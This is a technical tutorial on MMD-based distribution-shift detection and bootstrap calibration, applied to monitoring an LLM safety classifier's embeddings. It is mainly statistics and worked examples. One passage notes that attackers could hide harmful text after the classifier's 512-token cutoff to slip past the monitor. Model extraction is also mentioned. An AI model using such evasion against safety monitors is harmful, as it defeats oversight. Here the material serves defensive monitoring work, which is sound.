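# Detecting distribution change with maximum mean discrepancy on neural-network embeddings, and calibrating the test by bootstrap

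## Why test a window of inputs against a reference sample

Distribution change detection checks whether the data now reaching a system still resemble the data used to develop it. This matters especially for trained classifiers, which return an answer for any input and have no built-in signal for unfamiliar ones. One widely used detector compares the internal activations of the classifier's neural network on recent inputs with its activations on a stored sample of ordinary inputs. It measures the difference with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and raises an alarm when the distance is larger than chance would explain. Engineers estimate how large a distance chance alone produces by reshuffling or resampling the data many times, which papers on MMD often call the bootstrap.

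The running example is a safety classifier, a model that reads each prompt a user sends to a large language model and estimates whether the prompt is unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how current classifiers work. The classifier is itself a language model, instructed to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability comes from the raw weights it assigns to those words, rescaled to sum to one. So every prompt gets a number between 0 and 1, even one in a dialect that the training data hardly contained. The number also tends to be extreme. When Liu and colleagues ran nine such models on twelve benchmarks, several put most of their predictions between 90% and 100% confidence. Even the model best calibrated on prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence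 and its accuracy.

### Silent failure

Prompts change after deployment. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared prompts across time, user groups and regions in WildChat, a collection of real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. Their main similarity measure, on which a value near 0 means that two sets of text barely overlap, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between regions. Models fine-tuned on the wrong period, group or region lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models fine-tuned on matching prompts. The study is good evidence that prompts change, but only indirect evidence of how the change affects a safety classifier, because its models answer prompts rather than classify them.

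Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple toxicity classifier on a language model's activations, froze it, and then disturbed the activations to imitate an update of the underlying model. The classifier's score for ranking toxic text above harmless text fell from 85–90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They report that 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, though their other figures imply nearer 80%. This can happen because confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, and random noise can push an input to the wrong side without bringing it any closer to the boundary.

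Sahoo and colleagues give the size of the disturbance as 2% of the length of the activation vector, but their formula adds independent Gaussian noise to all 896 coordinates, which makes the disturbance about 60% of the length. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. These doubts don't undermine the narrower point that average confidence can look tolerable when accuracy has been lost.

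Correct labels would reveal a classifier's failure, but they arrive late. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies the true labels, and that periodic offline evaluation may take days or weeks to find the drop. Until then, a test for change can use only the prompts and what the network computes from them.

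### The vocabulary of the test

For each prompt, the safety classifier computes a score and an embedding, and a monitor can record both. The score is a single number, here the probability of "unsafe". The embedding is a vector of activations, usually from the penultimate layer, which the final layer uses to compute the score. A request for a recipe and a question about tax can both score 0.02 and have very different embeddings.

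The reference sample is a stored set of prompts from a period the operator believes was normal. The window is the batch of w recent prompts under test. Leong's main experiments use windows of 100 and 200 prompts.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Its null hypothesis is that they do, which here means that the window is another draw from the traffic that produced the reference sample. The test computes a statistic from both sets, a single number that grows as they become less alike. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that unchanged traffic would produce a difference at least this large in about one window out of a hundred, not that there is a 99% chance that the traffic has changed.

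The test fires when the p-value is at or below a target α, which the operator fixes in advance, often at 0.05. The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often the test fires when nothing has changed. With α at 0.05 and one new window an hour, ordinary traffic sets off slightly more than one alarm a day on average. Power is the probability that the test fires when the traffic has changed, so a test with a power of 0.8 misses about one changed window in five.

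The operator can choose α but not the power, which depends on w, on the kind of change, and on the mixing rate, meaning the fraction of the window that comes from the changed distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that no test can guarantee power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the change. Its demonstration can be adapted to the safety classifier. Suppose a script replaces the live users and sends prompts drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of 10,000 genuine ones. The distribution is now very different, since only 10,000 prompts are possible. Yet a window of 100 will contain no repeated prompt about 61% of the time, and a window without repeats looks exactly like 100 ordinary prompts. Enlarging the pool makes the change even harder to detect. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore never establishes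 that it is true. At most, it is evidence against large changes of the kinds the test detects well.

### One input or a whole window

"Out-of-distribution detection" can mean judging whether a single prompt is so unlike the training data that the classifier's answer shouldn't be trusted, or judging whether the mixture of prompts in a batch has changed. MMD does the second task, and people who confuse the two expect the wrong thing from it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that the batch problem reduces to anomaly detection when the batch holds one example.

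The distribution of inputs can change even when no single input is unusual. Suppose that coding questions made up 30% of the prompts last month and make up 70% now. Each prompt is still familiar, so a detector that checks prompts one at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses a security problem of this kind. In a model extraction attack, an attacker sends a language model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it. Each query is plausible by itself, so the attack has to be detected from weak shifts that accumulate over a window of traffic.

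Running a single-input detector on every input in the window and pooling the results can miss a change in the population. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) found this in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, where they tested two measures of a classifier's uncertainty that take little compute, its highest class probability and the entropy of its output. They computed each measure for every input in the window and the reference sample, then compared the two groups' averages with a t-test. For example, if the coding questions are as easy to classify as the prompts they replaced, average uncertainty stays the same.

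A window test is unreliable for catching a single bad prompt. In a window of 200, one prompt contributes only 1/200 of each average that enters the statistic, so its effect is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the case where only a tenth of the batch is anomalous. An operator who cares about both rare strange prompts and slow changes in the mixture of prompts needs a separate detector for each.

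### Covariate shift and label shift

Let x be a prompt and y its true label, safe or unsafe. Let p be the old distribution and q the new one. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two ways p can change into q.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). For example, a product launch in Brazil might bring in many Portuguese prompts, but any given prompt would be as safe or unsafe as before. In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). For example, a jailbreak recipe might go viral and raise the unsafe share of traffic from 2% to 10% without changing what unsafe prompts look like.

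Label shift also moves the distribution of inputs. In the jailbreak example, 8 percentage points of traffic shift from safe to unsafe prompts. MMD compares averages, so its population value here is 8% of its value between purely safe and purely unsafe prompts. That can be a small signal in a window of 100, even though the number of dangerous prompts has gone up fivefold.

The test uses only x, so an alarm could reflect covariate shift, label shift or both, and real changes often combine them. Leong's benchmark compares benign reference prompts with mostly harmful shifted ones, and Leong notes that an alarm responds to class composition as well as wording. The kind of shift still matters when choosing whether to monitor embeddings or classifier outputs. Arnal and colleagues argue that a classifier's outputs already summarise most of what the network has extracted about the label, so label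 shift should show up well in them, whereas covariate shift may change the inputs considerably but barely affect the outputs. If they are right, the case for monitoring embeddings is strongest under covariate shift.

No test on inputs can detect the third possibility, a change in p(y|x) alone. This happens if, for example, the company rewrites its policy so that prompts about lock-picking now count as unsafe, but the prompts themselves stay the same. Many authors reserve the term "concept drift" for this case, but *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), which applies MMD to malware classifiers, uses it for changes in the underlying data distribution generally.

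### The detector in five steps

1. **Store the reference.** The operator collects prompts from a normal period, embeds them with the classifier's network and freezes the result. Freezing matters because a reference that keeps updating can follow a slow change and absorb it.
2. **Embed the window.** The network computes an embedding on the way to every score, so the monitor only has to save it. The network must be the same version that embedded the reference, or the test will register the software update as a change in the users.
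3. **Compute the statistic.** MMD is the distance between the averages of the two sets after a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points, has mapped each embedding to a richer set of features.
4. **Compare it with a threshold.** The threshold is the value that the statistic would exceed with probability α if nothing had changed. Leong estimates it from 1,000 random reshuffles of the reference embeddings.
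5. **Raise the alarm.** When the statistic is above the threshold, somebody samples the recent prompts, labels them and finds out what happened.

In live use the window usually slides, with each new prompt replacing the oldest. If the window size w is 100, two successive windows share 99 prompts, and the monitor can't raise an alarm until the first 100 prompts have arrived. A larger window gives more power against a change that has fully taken hold, but it dilutes a recent change with old prompts for longer. This can lengthen the detection latency, the number of inputs between the start of the change and the alarm. The size of the reference sample is also a tradeoff. Bar-Shalom and colleagues object that standard two-sample detectors process the entire reference sample for every window, which rules them out for very large datasets, and that using only part of the sample reduces performance.

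### Where the method comes from

The kernel test began as a general statistical method. In *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (2006), Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed the distance between kernel averages as a test statistic, and their 2012 paper set out the full theory. They had in mind applications such as deciding whether gene-expression measurements from two laboratories could be pooled, or which columns of two databases held the same kind of entry. Rabanser and colleagues applied the test to monitoring neural networks in a broad comparison on image data, running MMD and simpler tests on several compressed representations of the inputs, including a classifier's outputs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues later included MMD on a classifier's embeddings among the baselines for their own detector. Leong's preprint applies that version to safety classifiers, but its main experiment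 uses a test on the scores, and the MMD detector is tested separately on a smaller set of cases.

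## Computing the maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of embeddings

The simplest way to compare two sets of embeddings is to measure the distance between their averages. This detects a change if the embeddings in the window have all moved in one direction, but not if they have only spread out, because points that moved left cancel points that moved right. Adding features solves this problem. If x is a single number, averaging the pair (x, x²) also detects a change in variance, and adding x³ detects a change in skew. MMD maps every point to a very long list of such features, averages the lists within each sample, and takes the distance between the two averages.

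Nobody has to write the lists down. A kernel k(x, y) returns the inner product of the feature lists of x and y, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the distance between two averages depends only on inner products. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the points and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The value is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points many bandwidths apart. This kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list of features, but computing k takes only one distance and one exponential.

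Statisticians call the average feature list of a distribution its mean embedding, or kernel mean. The name "kernel mean" avoids confusion with the neural network's embeddings. If μp is the kernel mean of the reference distribution p, and μq is the kernel mean of the window's distribution q, then MMD is the length of their difference, ‖μp − μq‖.

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition, which Gretton and colleagues give first. MMD is the largest difference between the average of f under p and its average under q, over all functions f that are weighted sums of the features with squared weights adding up to at most 1. For a given f, this difference is the inner product of its weights with μp − μq. It is largest when the weights form a unit vector in the direction of μp − μq, and it then equals the length of μp − μq, so the two definitions agree. Gretton and colleagues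 call the maximising f the witness function. Up to scale, its value at a prompt is the prompt's average similarity to prompts from p minus its average similarity to prompts from q.

### When zero distance means equal distributions

If a kernel has only a few features, two different distributions can have the same kernel mean. The kernel (1 + xy)² has the features 1, √2·x and x², so its MMD depends only on means and variances. Gretton and colleagues give the degree-two polynomial kernel as an example that can't separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). For instance, suppose one distribution puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1, and the other puts half on 0 and a quarter each on −√2 and √2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the polynomial MMD is zero, while the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.036.

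A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different kernel means, so that MMD is zero only when p = q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and a formula in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) helps to explain why. The averages of cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) over a distribution, taken at every frequency ω, give its characteristic function, which determines the distribution completely. For any kernel that depends only on x − y, the squared MMD is a weighted average, over all frequencies, of the squared gap between the two distributions' characteristic functions. The Gaussian kernel puts some weight on every frequency, so this average can be zero only if the two characteristic functions are equal.

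This guarantee concerns the true distributions and doesn't determine how many prompts a test needs. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that simple kernels often give complex distributions different but close kernel means, so they are hard to tell apart from samples. The guarantee also covers only what goes into the kernel. If the safety classifier's network maps two different kinds of prompt to the same embedding, the MMD between their embeddings is zero whatever the kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the similarity of the network's features and multiplying the sum by a second kernel on the raw inputs, which keeps the combined kernel characteristic.

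### From three expectations to an estimate

Expanding ‖μp − μq‖² gives the inner product of μp with itself, plus that of μq with itself, minus twice the inner product of μp with μq. An inner product of two averages is an average of inner products, and the kernel supplies those. So:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from p, y and y′ are independent draws from q, and E is the expected value. The squared MMD is the average similarity within p plus the average similarity within q, minus twice the average similarity between p and q.

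Compared with a window that has changed completely, a window in which only a fraction ε has changed has its MMD multiplied by ε and its squared MMD by ε². In the earlier jailbreak example, these factors are 8% and 0.64%.

A monitor has samples and must estimate the three expectations. With m reference embeddings x₁, …, xₘ and w window embeddings y₁, …, y_w, the unbiased estimate has three terms:

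- the average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j, that is, the sum divided by m(m − 1);
- plus the average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j, that is, the sum divided by w(w − 1);
- minus twice the average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all mw cross pairs.

The first two terms leave out the pairs with i = j because the expectations are over two independent draws. The Gaussian kernel of a point with itself is always 1, so including these pairs would inflate the average.

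The biased estimate keeps the diagonal and divides by m² and w² instead. It is the squared distance between the two samples' average feature lists. When the distribution has not changed, it exceeds zero on average by (1/m + 1/w)(1 − s), where s is the expected similarity of two independent prompts. With 1,000 reference prompts, a window of 100 and s = 0.6, the excess is 0.0044. The excess does no harm if the threshold comes from the same formula, but it makes the raw numbers hard to compare between tools. Gretton and colleagues define their biased statistic as the square root of this estimate. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation page for the detector in the open-source library Alibi Detect, describes unbiased estimates of the squared value.

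### A calculation by hand

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with reference set {0, 1, 2, 3} and window {4, 5, 6, 7}. The kernel is exp(−d²/2), which has bandwidth 1, so the discrepancy depends only on the distances d between points.

| Distance d | exp(−d²/2) | Pairs within the reference | Pairs within the window | Pairs across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6065 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1353 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
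| 3 | 0.0111 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | below 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The similarities of the six pairs within the reference sum to 2.101, an average of 0.350. The window has the same spacing, so its average is also 0.350. The similarities of the sixteen pairs between the reference and the window sum to 0.912, an average of 0.057. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is 0.350 + 0.350 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.586.

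For the biased estimate, each within-sample average also includes the four diagonal kernel values, which all equal 1, and becomes (4 + 2 × 2.101)/16 = 0.513. The result is 0.911, or 0.955 after taking the square root. The diagonal accounts for the whole difference between this estimate and the unbiased 0.586, and the difference is large because the samples are tiny. Deciding from either estimate whether the distributions differ requires a threshold, which the permutation test can supply.

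### Why the estimate can be negative

If the same eight numbers are instead assigned alternately, the reference is {0, 2, 4, 6} and the window is {1, 3, 5, 7}. Each point's nearest neighbours are then in the other sample, so the within-sample averages fall to 0.068 each, the cross average rises to 0.269, and the unbiased estimate is −0.402.

The unbiased estimate of the squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself cannot. When the distributions are equal, the true value is zero, so an estimate that is right on average and sometimes positive must sometimes be negative. The biased estimate is itself a squared distance between two averages, so it is never negative. For the alternating samples it is 0.064. A negative value on a monitoring dashboard means that the window and the reference are at least as similar as two samples from one distribution usually are, and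 is not a sign of a bug.

### Unequal sample sizes

Many papers print a shorter formula for samples of equal size. It pairs each xᵢ with yᵢ and averages k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) over i ≠ j, which drops the cross terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ). *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that this version is unbiased but has slightly higher variance and depends on the order of the samples. In the hand example, pairing 0 with 4, 1 with 5 and so on gives 0.549, while listing the window backwards gives 0.651. This difference shrinks as the samples grow, because the dropped terms become a tiny share of the total. A monitor usually has a large reference and a small window, so it needs the three-term formula.

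### The cost, and caching the reference

Both estimates require evaluating the kernel for every pair of points. With N = m + w embeddings of dimension D, the number of operations grows as N²D. A reference of m = 10,000 prompts and a window of w = 100 require about 51 million kernel evaluations, 98% of which are between two reference prompts.

Those 50 million similarities don't change from one window to the next. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) computes the reference-to-reference sum once, at set-up, and keeps only the total. When the window slides by one prompt, the monitor adds the new prompt's similarities to the other two sums and subtracts the departing prompt's. In the example, each new prompt then requires 10,000 comparisons with the reference and 99 with the rest of the window, which gives the exact statistic with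 about one five-thousandth of the full calculation.

The cached total is valid only while the reference prompts and the bandwidth stay the same. Alibi Detect can infer the bandwidth from the reference at set-up or recompute it for every batch, and only the first setting is compatible with a cached total. The cached total is also not enough for a permutation test that reshuffles the reference and the current window together, because each reshuffle moves prompts between the two groups. Caching suits a monitor that fixes its threshold in advance, as Leong's does.

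### Averaging over blocks

Block averaging reduces computation by skipping most of the pairs. *B-tests* (Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko, 2013) splits n points from each distribution into blocks of size B, computes the unbiased estimate inside each block and averages the results. The running time grows as nB instead of n², which is n^1.5 for blocks of size √n. Blocks of two give the linear-time statistic of Gretton and colleagues, which needs only constant memory and can run on a stream. The average over many independent blocks is also approximately normal, so the threshold can be computed from a formula without resampling.

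The block statistic is noisier than the full one. When nothing has changed, its variance is proportional to 1/(nB), compared with 1/n² for the full statistic. Zaremba and colleagues measured the effect by counting the samples each test needed to bring both false alarms and misses down to 5%. They used a hard artificial problem, two 5 × 5 grids of Gaussian clusters that differ only in the shape of the clusters.

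| Statistic | Samples needed | Seconds for 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 2 | 26,400 | 0.0012 |
| Blocks of 8 | 3,850 | 0.0039 |
| Blocks of √n | 886 | 0.0572 |
| All pairs, threshold by bootstrap | 190 | 129 |

Finding the threshold took most of the 129 seconds. With an approximate formula for the threshold, the all-pairs statistic took 0.27 seconds and needed 183 samples, but the formula is not guaranteed to be accurate. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, also found that MMD does better with fewer, larger blocks. They split 5,000 points per sample into blocks, shifted the mean slightly in all 100 dimensions, and missed fewer changes as the blocks grew.

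Block averaging is a poor fit for the safety classifier because it saves computation, and caching has already made the pairs quick to compute. The window holds 100 prompts, and splitting them into ten blocks of ten would roughly triple the standard deviation of the statistic under no change, compared with using all the pairs among 100 prompts a side. Zaremba and colleagues recommend the full statistic when data are limited, and blocks when data are plentiful and time is short.

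Other methods choose which points to keep more carefully. *Compress Then Test* (2023) treats block tests as a kind of subsampling and offers a near-linear-time alternative. It uses kernel thinning, which replaces a sample with a small subset that has nearly the same kernel mean. Choi and Kim note that the test's power guarantee holds only under specific assumptions about the distributions.

### Random Fourier features

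The Gaussian kernel's feature list is infinite, so a monitor can't store the reference's average list. Random Fourier features replace it with a finite list. The operator draws R random frequency vectors once, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each dimension. For each frequency ω, the embedding x contributes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), and the operator divides the resulting 2R numbers by √R. The inner product of two such lists is an unbiased estimate of the kernel, which follows from the same frequency formula that makes the Gaussian kernel characteristic. The Euclidean distance between the two sets' average lists then estimates MMD, and the number of operations falls from about N²D to about NRD.

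This works well for a monitor. With R = 500, the whole reference set is stored as one vector of 1,000 numbers, however many prompts went into it. Each new prompt needs 500 inner products with the frequencies, instead of the roughly 10,000 kernel evaluations needed with caching alone.

The drawback is that the test now compares the two characteristic functions at only R frequencies. Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed R there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions on which the test's power stays barely above α, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses distributions whose characteristic functions coincide over a range that is likely to contain all the sampled frequencies. Letting R grow with the sample size removes the problem when the kernel is characteristic. For sufficiently smooth distributions, the test with a suitable R can also detect differences as small as the full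 test can, up to a constant factor, in less than quadratic time.

Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, compared the approximation with exact MMD on synthetic 768-dimensional embeddings, using R = 500 and 500 embeddings per sample. The two methods agreed in all three scenarios, but every p-value under drift was below 0.001, so the changes were easy to detect and the results give little evidence that the methods would agree on subtle changes. With no drift, the approximate value was 0.039 and the exact value was 0.000. Under mild drift, they were 0.068 and 0.056.

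The diagonal terms explain this upward bias better than the random projection, which Yang blames. Yang's approximate formula is the squared distance between two sample averages, which is a biased estimate because it includes those terms. The bandwidth was the median distance, so a typical pair has similarity exp(−1/2), or 0.607, and the expected excess is (1/500 + 1/500)(1 − 0.607) ≈ 0.0016. Its square root is 0.040. Adding 0.0016 to 0.056² and taking the square root gives 0.069. Both results are within 0.001 of Yang's figures, provided that those figures are square roots and that the exact column uses the unbiased estimate. If so, drawing more frequencies would reduce the noise but not the bias, which is what Yang found. Dropping the diagonal terms would remove the bias without increasing the computational complexity.

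## Which embedding and which kernel

Before testing, the operator must choose an embedding to represent each prompt and a kernel to compare embeddings. Neither choice affects the false alarm rate much, provided the operator makes it without looking at the window, but both determine which changes a window of 100 or 200 prompts can reveal. In experiments on a related problem, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) varies the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel from 0.1 to 10. The false alarm rate stays close to 0.05 throughout, while the power changes.

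### From raw inputs to embeddings

A kernel on raw inputs needs a useful distance between them, which rarely exists. Prompts are strings of different lengths, and two requests for the same recipe may share hardly any words. Images have a fixed number of pixels, but moving an object slightly changes many of them without changing what the picture shows.

Tests on CIFAR-10.1 show how much this matters. It is a set of 2,031 small photographs collected to imitate the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, but classifiers do worse on it, so researchers suspected that the two distributions differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues tuned the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on 1,000 images from each set, tested on 1,031 others, and detected a difference in only 32% of runs. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) applied MMD to the features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet,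 a much larger photograph collection, and detected the difference in 88% of runs with 500 images per set. They concede that the outside training data makes the comparison with earlier tests unfair. This is less of a concern for an operator who already has a trained classifier to monitor.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that, across the many shifts they compared, two-sample tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier had first compressed the inputs.

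### What the penultimate layer keeps

The safety classifier's final layer computes a raw weight for each of the words "safe" and "unsafe" by taking the inner product of the embedding with a fixed vector for that word. The score therefore depends only on where the embedding lies along a single direction, the difference between the two word vectors. If a change in traffic moves the embeddings at right angles to that direction, every score stays the same, but a test on embeddings can still detect the change. The distribution of scores can't change unless the distribution of embeddings does, because the score is a function of the embedding. The softmax outputs of a ten-class classifier are ten probabilities that sum to one, so they vary in at most nine dimensions.

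Embeddings lose information too, and no choice of kernel can restore it. Training pushes the network to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones and does little to preserve other differences. If the network gives the Spanish and Portuguese versions of a request the same embedding, the monitor can't detect users switching between them. More worryingly, if the classifier cuts off every prompt after 512 tokens, attackers could place harmful text after the cut without changing the distribution of embeddings.

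Some of this loss is useful, because a real change is easier to detect when the representation drops irrelevant variation. An alarm from the classifier's own embeddings also concerns features the network computed to reach its verdict. Earlier layers generally keep more surface detail, such as formatting and language, and are less closely tied to the verdict.

### Other sources of features

Guille-Escuret and colleagues used a self-supervised network, which learns without labels. It had learned to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, for example cropped and recoloured, and different features to different images. This training does not favour the differences that matter for a particular set of classes. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 to compare the network's features with those of the classifier trained with labels, using 100 random draws at each sample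 size.

| Images per set | Power, self-supervised features | Power, features trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| 200 | 0.702 | 0.305 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.154 | 0.103 |

Both versions had a power of 1.00 at 1,000 and 2,000 images. The results at 2,000 mean little, because draws of 2,000 from only 2,031 images are nearly identical and can't count as 100 separate experiments.

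Which embedding works better depends on the change. When an attacker had perturbed images slightly to make a classifier err, a batch of 20 perturbed images got a larger statistic than an ordinary batch 98.8% of the time with self-supervised features and 57.5% with label-trained features, where 50% is chance. For batches of three photographs of plants, which were outside the labelled classes, the label-trained features did slightly better, with 91.8% against 88.3%.

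For prompts, the corresponding choice would be a general-purpose text encoder, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Its embeddings might shift with a new language or topic that barely changes the safety classifier's embeddings. But the operator would have to run a second network on every prompt, and the test can raise alarms about changes that have no effect on the classifier. Liu and colleagues warn that any kernel built from features learned for another task depends on those features suiting the difference at hand, which is hard to know in advance. An operator with enough compute for both networks could run a test on each set of embeddings, with a smaller α for each test.

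### What high dimension does to power

Embeddings often have 768 or 2,048 dimensions, and MMD can be harder to tell from zero in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains that the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows, even if the estimation error stays the same. Some researchers had wrongly concluded that the test works equally well in any dimension, because Gretton and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that doesn't depend on the dimension.

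How the test's power changes with the dimension depends on how the difference between p and q grows. Suppose that p and q are normal distributions with independent coordinates of variance 1. If the mean moves by 1 in every coordinate, each added dimension brings new evidence, and in one such experiment by Gretton and colleagues the power fell only slowly. If the mean moves by 1 in a single coordinate, added dimensions bring only noise, and the power falls fast. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This divergence is a standard measure of how much evidence each observation carries about which distribution it came from, and it stays constant when the mean moves in a single coordinate.

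With the Gaussian kernel and a distance δ between the means, their formula for small δ is:

MMD² ≈ δ² / [σ²(1 + 2/σ²)^(D/2 + 1)]

The typical distance between two points is about √(2D). With the bandwidth σ set to that value, the squared MMD is roughly 0.3δ²/D. The chance variation of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√D, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√D.

In the monitoring example, if the reference holds 10,000 prompts, the window holds 100, and one coordinate shifts by half a standard deviation, the power at α = 0.05 is about 0.95 in 10 dimensions, 0.49 in 100 and 0.16 in 768. These figures come from the exact formula for a test that compares two average embeddings. The Gaussian kernel makes nearly the same comparison on such data at this bandwidth.

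Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated and most of their variance usually lies along far fewer than D directions, which lowers their effective dimension. The calculation is still a reason to doubt that a longer embedding makes a better monitor.

### When to reduce the dimension first

Principal component analysis keeps only the few directions along which a dataset varies most. In the example, keeping 10 of the 768 coordinates raises the power from 0.16 to 0.95 if the shifted coordinate is among them, but lowers it to the false alarm rate, 0.05, if it is not. The method helps when traffic changes along directions in which ordinary prompts already vary, for example when the mixture of familiar topics shifts. It can reduce power when a new kind of prompt activates a feature that was almost constant before, because such a feature has little variance in the reference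 data and is dropped first.

The operator should compute the components from prompts that are in neither the reference sample nor the window. Components fitted to the reference sample capture some of its accidental variation, so the reference sample is slightly more spread out along them than new prompts from the same distribution are. The test may then fire on unchanged traffic, especially if the reference sample is small.

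Random projections need no fitting. Liu and colleagues mention a result that a characteristic kernel on a single random projection of the data will almost surely detect any difference, given unlimited data. This gives little assurance for a window of 100. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/28 of the length of a shift.

The score is also a one-dimensional projection, along a direction trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. If the traffic changes along that direction, a test on scores avoids the noise from the other dimensions.

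### Why the reference must be held-out data

A network often gives its training examples more extreme scores and more widely separated embeddings than it gives new examples from the same distribution. If the reference sample consists of training prompts, the test can detect this difference and raise an alarm even when users have not changed. A larger window makes such false alarms more likely, because the test has more data with which to detect the difference.

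Training sets for safety classifiers can also be deliberately unrepresentative of live prompts. If half the training prompts are unsafe and only 2% of live prompts are, every window will differ from the training data. A held-out sample of live prompts from a normal period avoids both problems. Guille-Escuret and colleagues likewise used held-out data in their tests on small batches, drawing the ordinary images from ImageNet's validation set.

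If the company labels some of the reference prompts and trains the next version of the classifier on them, those prompts are no longer held-out data, and the company has to replace them before that version goes live. Repeatedly using the same held-out set to choose between models has a similar, weaker effect. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about the CIFAR-10 test set, which researchers have used to evaluate models for years.

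### Too narrow and too wide

Once the embedding is fixed, the only setting left to choose for the Gaussian kernel is its bandwidth. Suppose for simplicity that each embedding is a single number, that ordinary embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, and that the sample sizes are again 10,000 and 100. The table gives the true squared MMD divided by the standard deviation its estimate has when nothing has changed. This ratio must be about 2 for the test to detect a change in a typical window.

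| Bandwidth σ | Mean moves from 0 to 0.5 | Standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 (median distance) | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 0.008 |

With a bandwidth of 0.01, two embeddings count as similar only if they almost coincide. Nearly all pairs have a similarity of zero, so the estimate depends on the few very close pairs and is too noisy to detect either change.

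With a bandwidth of 100, every pair has a similarity close to 1. The kernel is then almost exactly 1 − d²/(2σ²), and the squared MMD becomes the squared difference between the means divided by σ². This is the best setting in the table for detecting a change in the mean, but it makes a change in the spread practically undetectable. The MMD for the change in mean is only 0.000025, which does no harm because the noise is even smaller.

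Some kernels have no bandwidth. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two embeddings after scaling each to length 1. MMD then measures only the distance between the average scaled embeddings, so, like MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel, it can miss changes that leave the average the same. It still detected the CIFAR difference, which suggests that real changes often move the average of a good representation.

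### The median heuristic

The usual default, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between points in the data. A pair at that distance has a similarity of about 0.61, so the kernel distinguishes near pairs from far ones across the distances that occur. Reddi and colleagues note that no theory establishes when this works well. In their experiments with normal distributions that differed in mean, it gave the highest power of the bandwidths they tried. With Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a kernel that falls off with distance rather than squared distance, much larger bandwidths did better.

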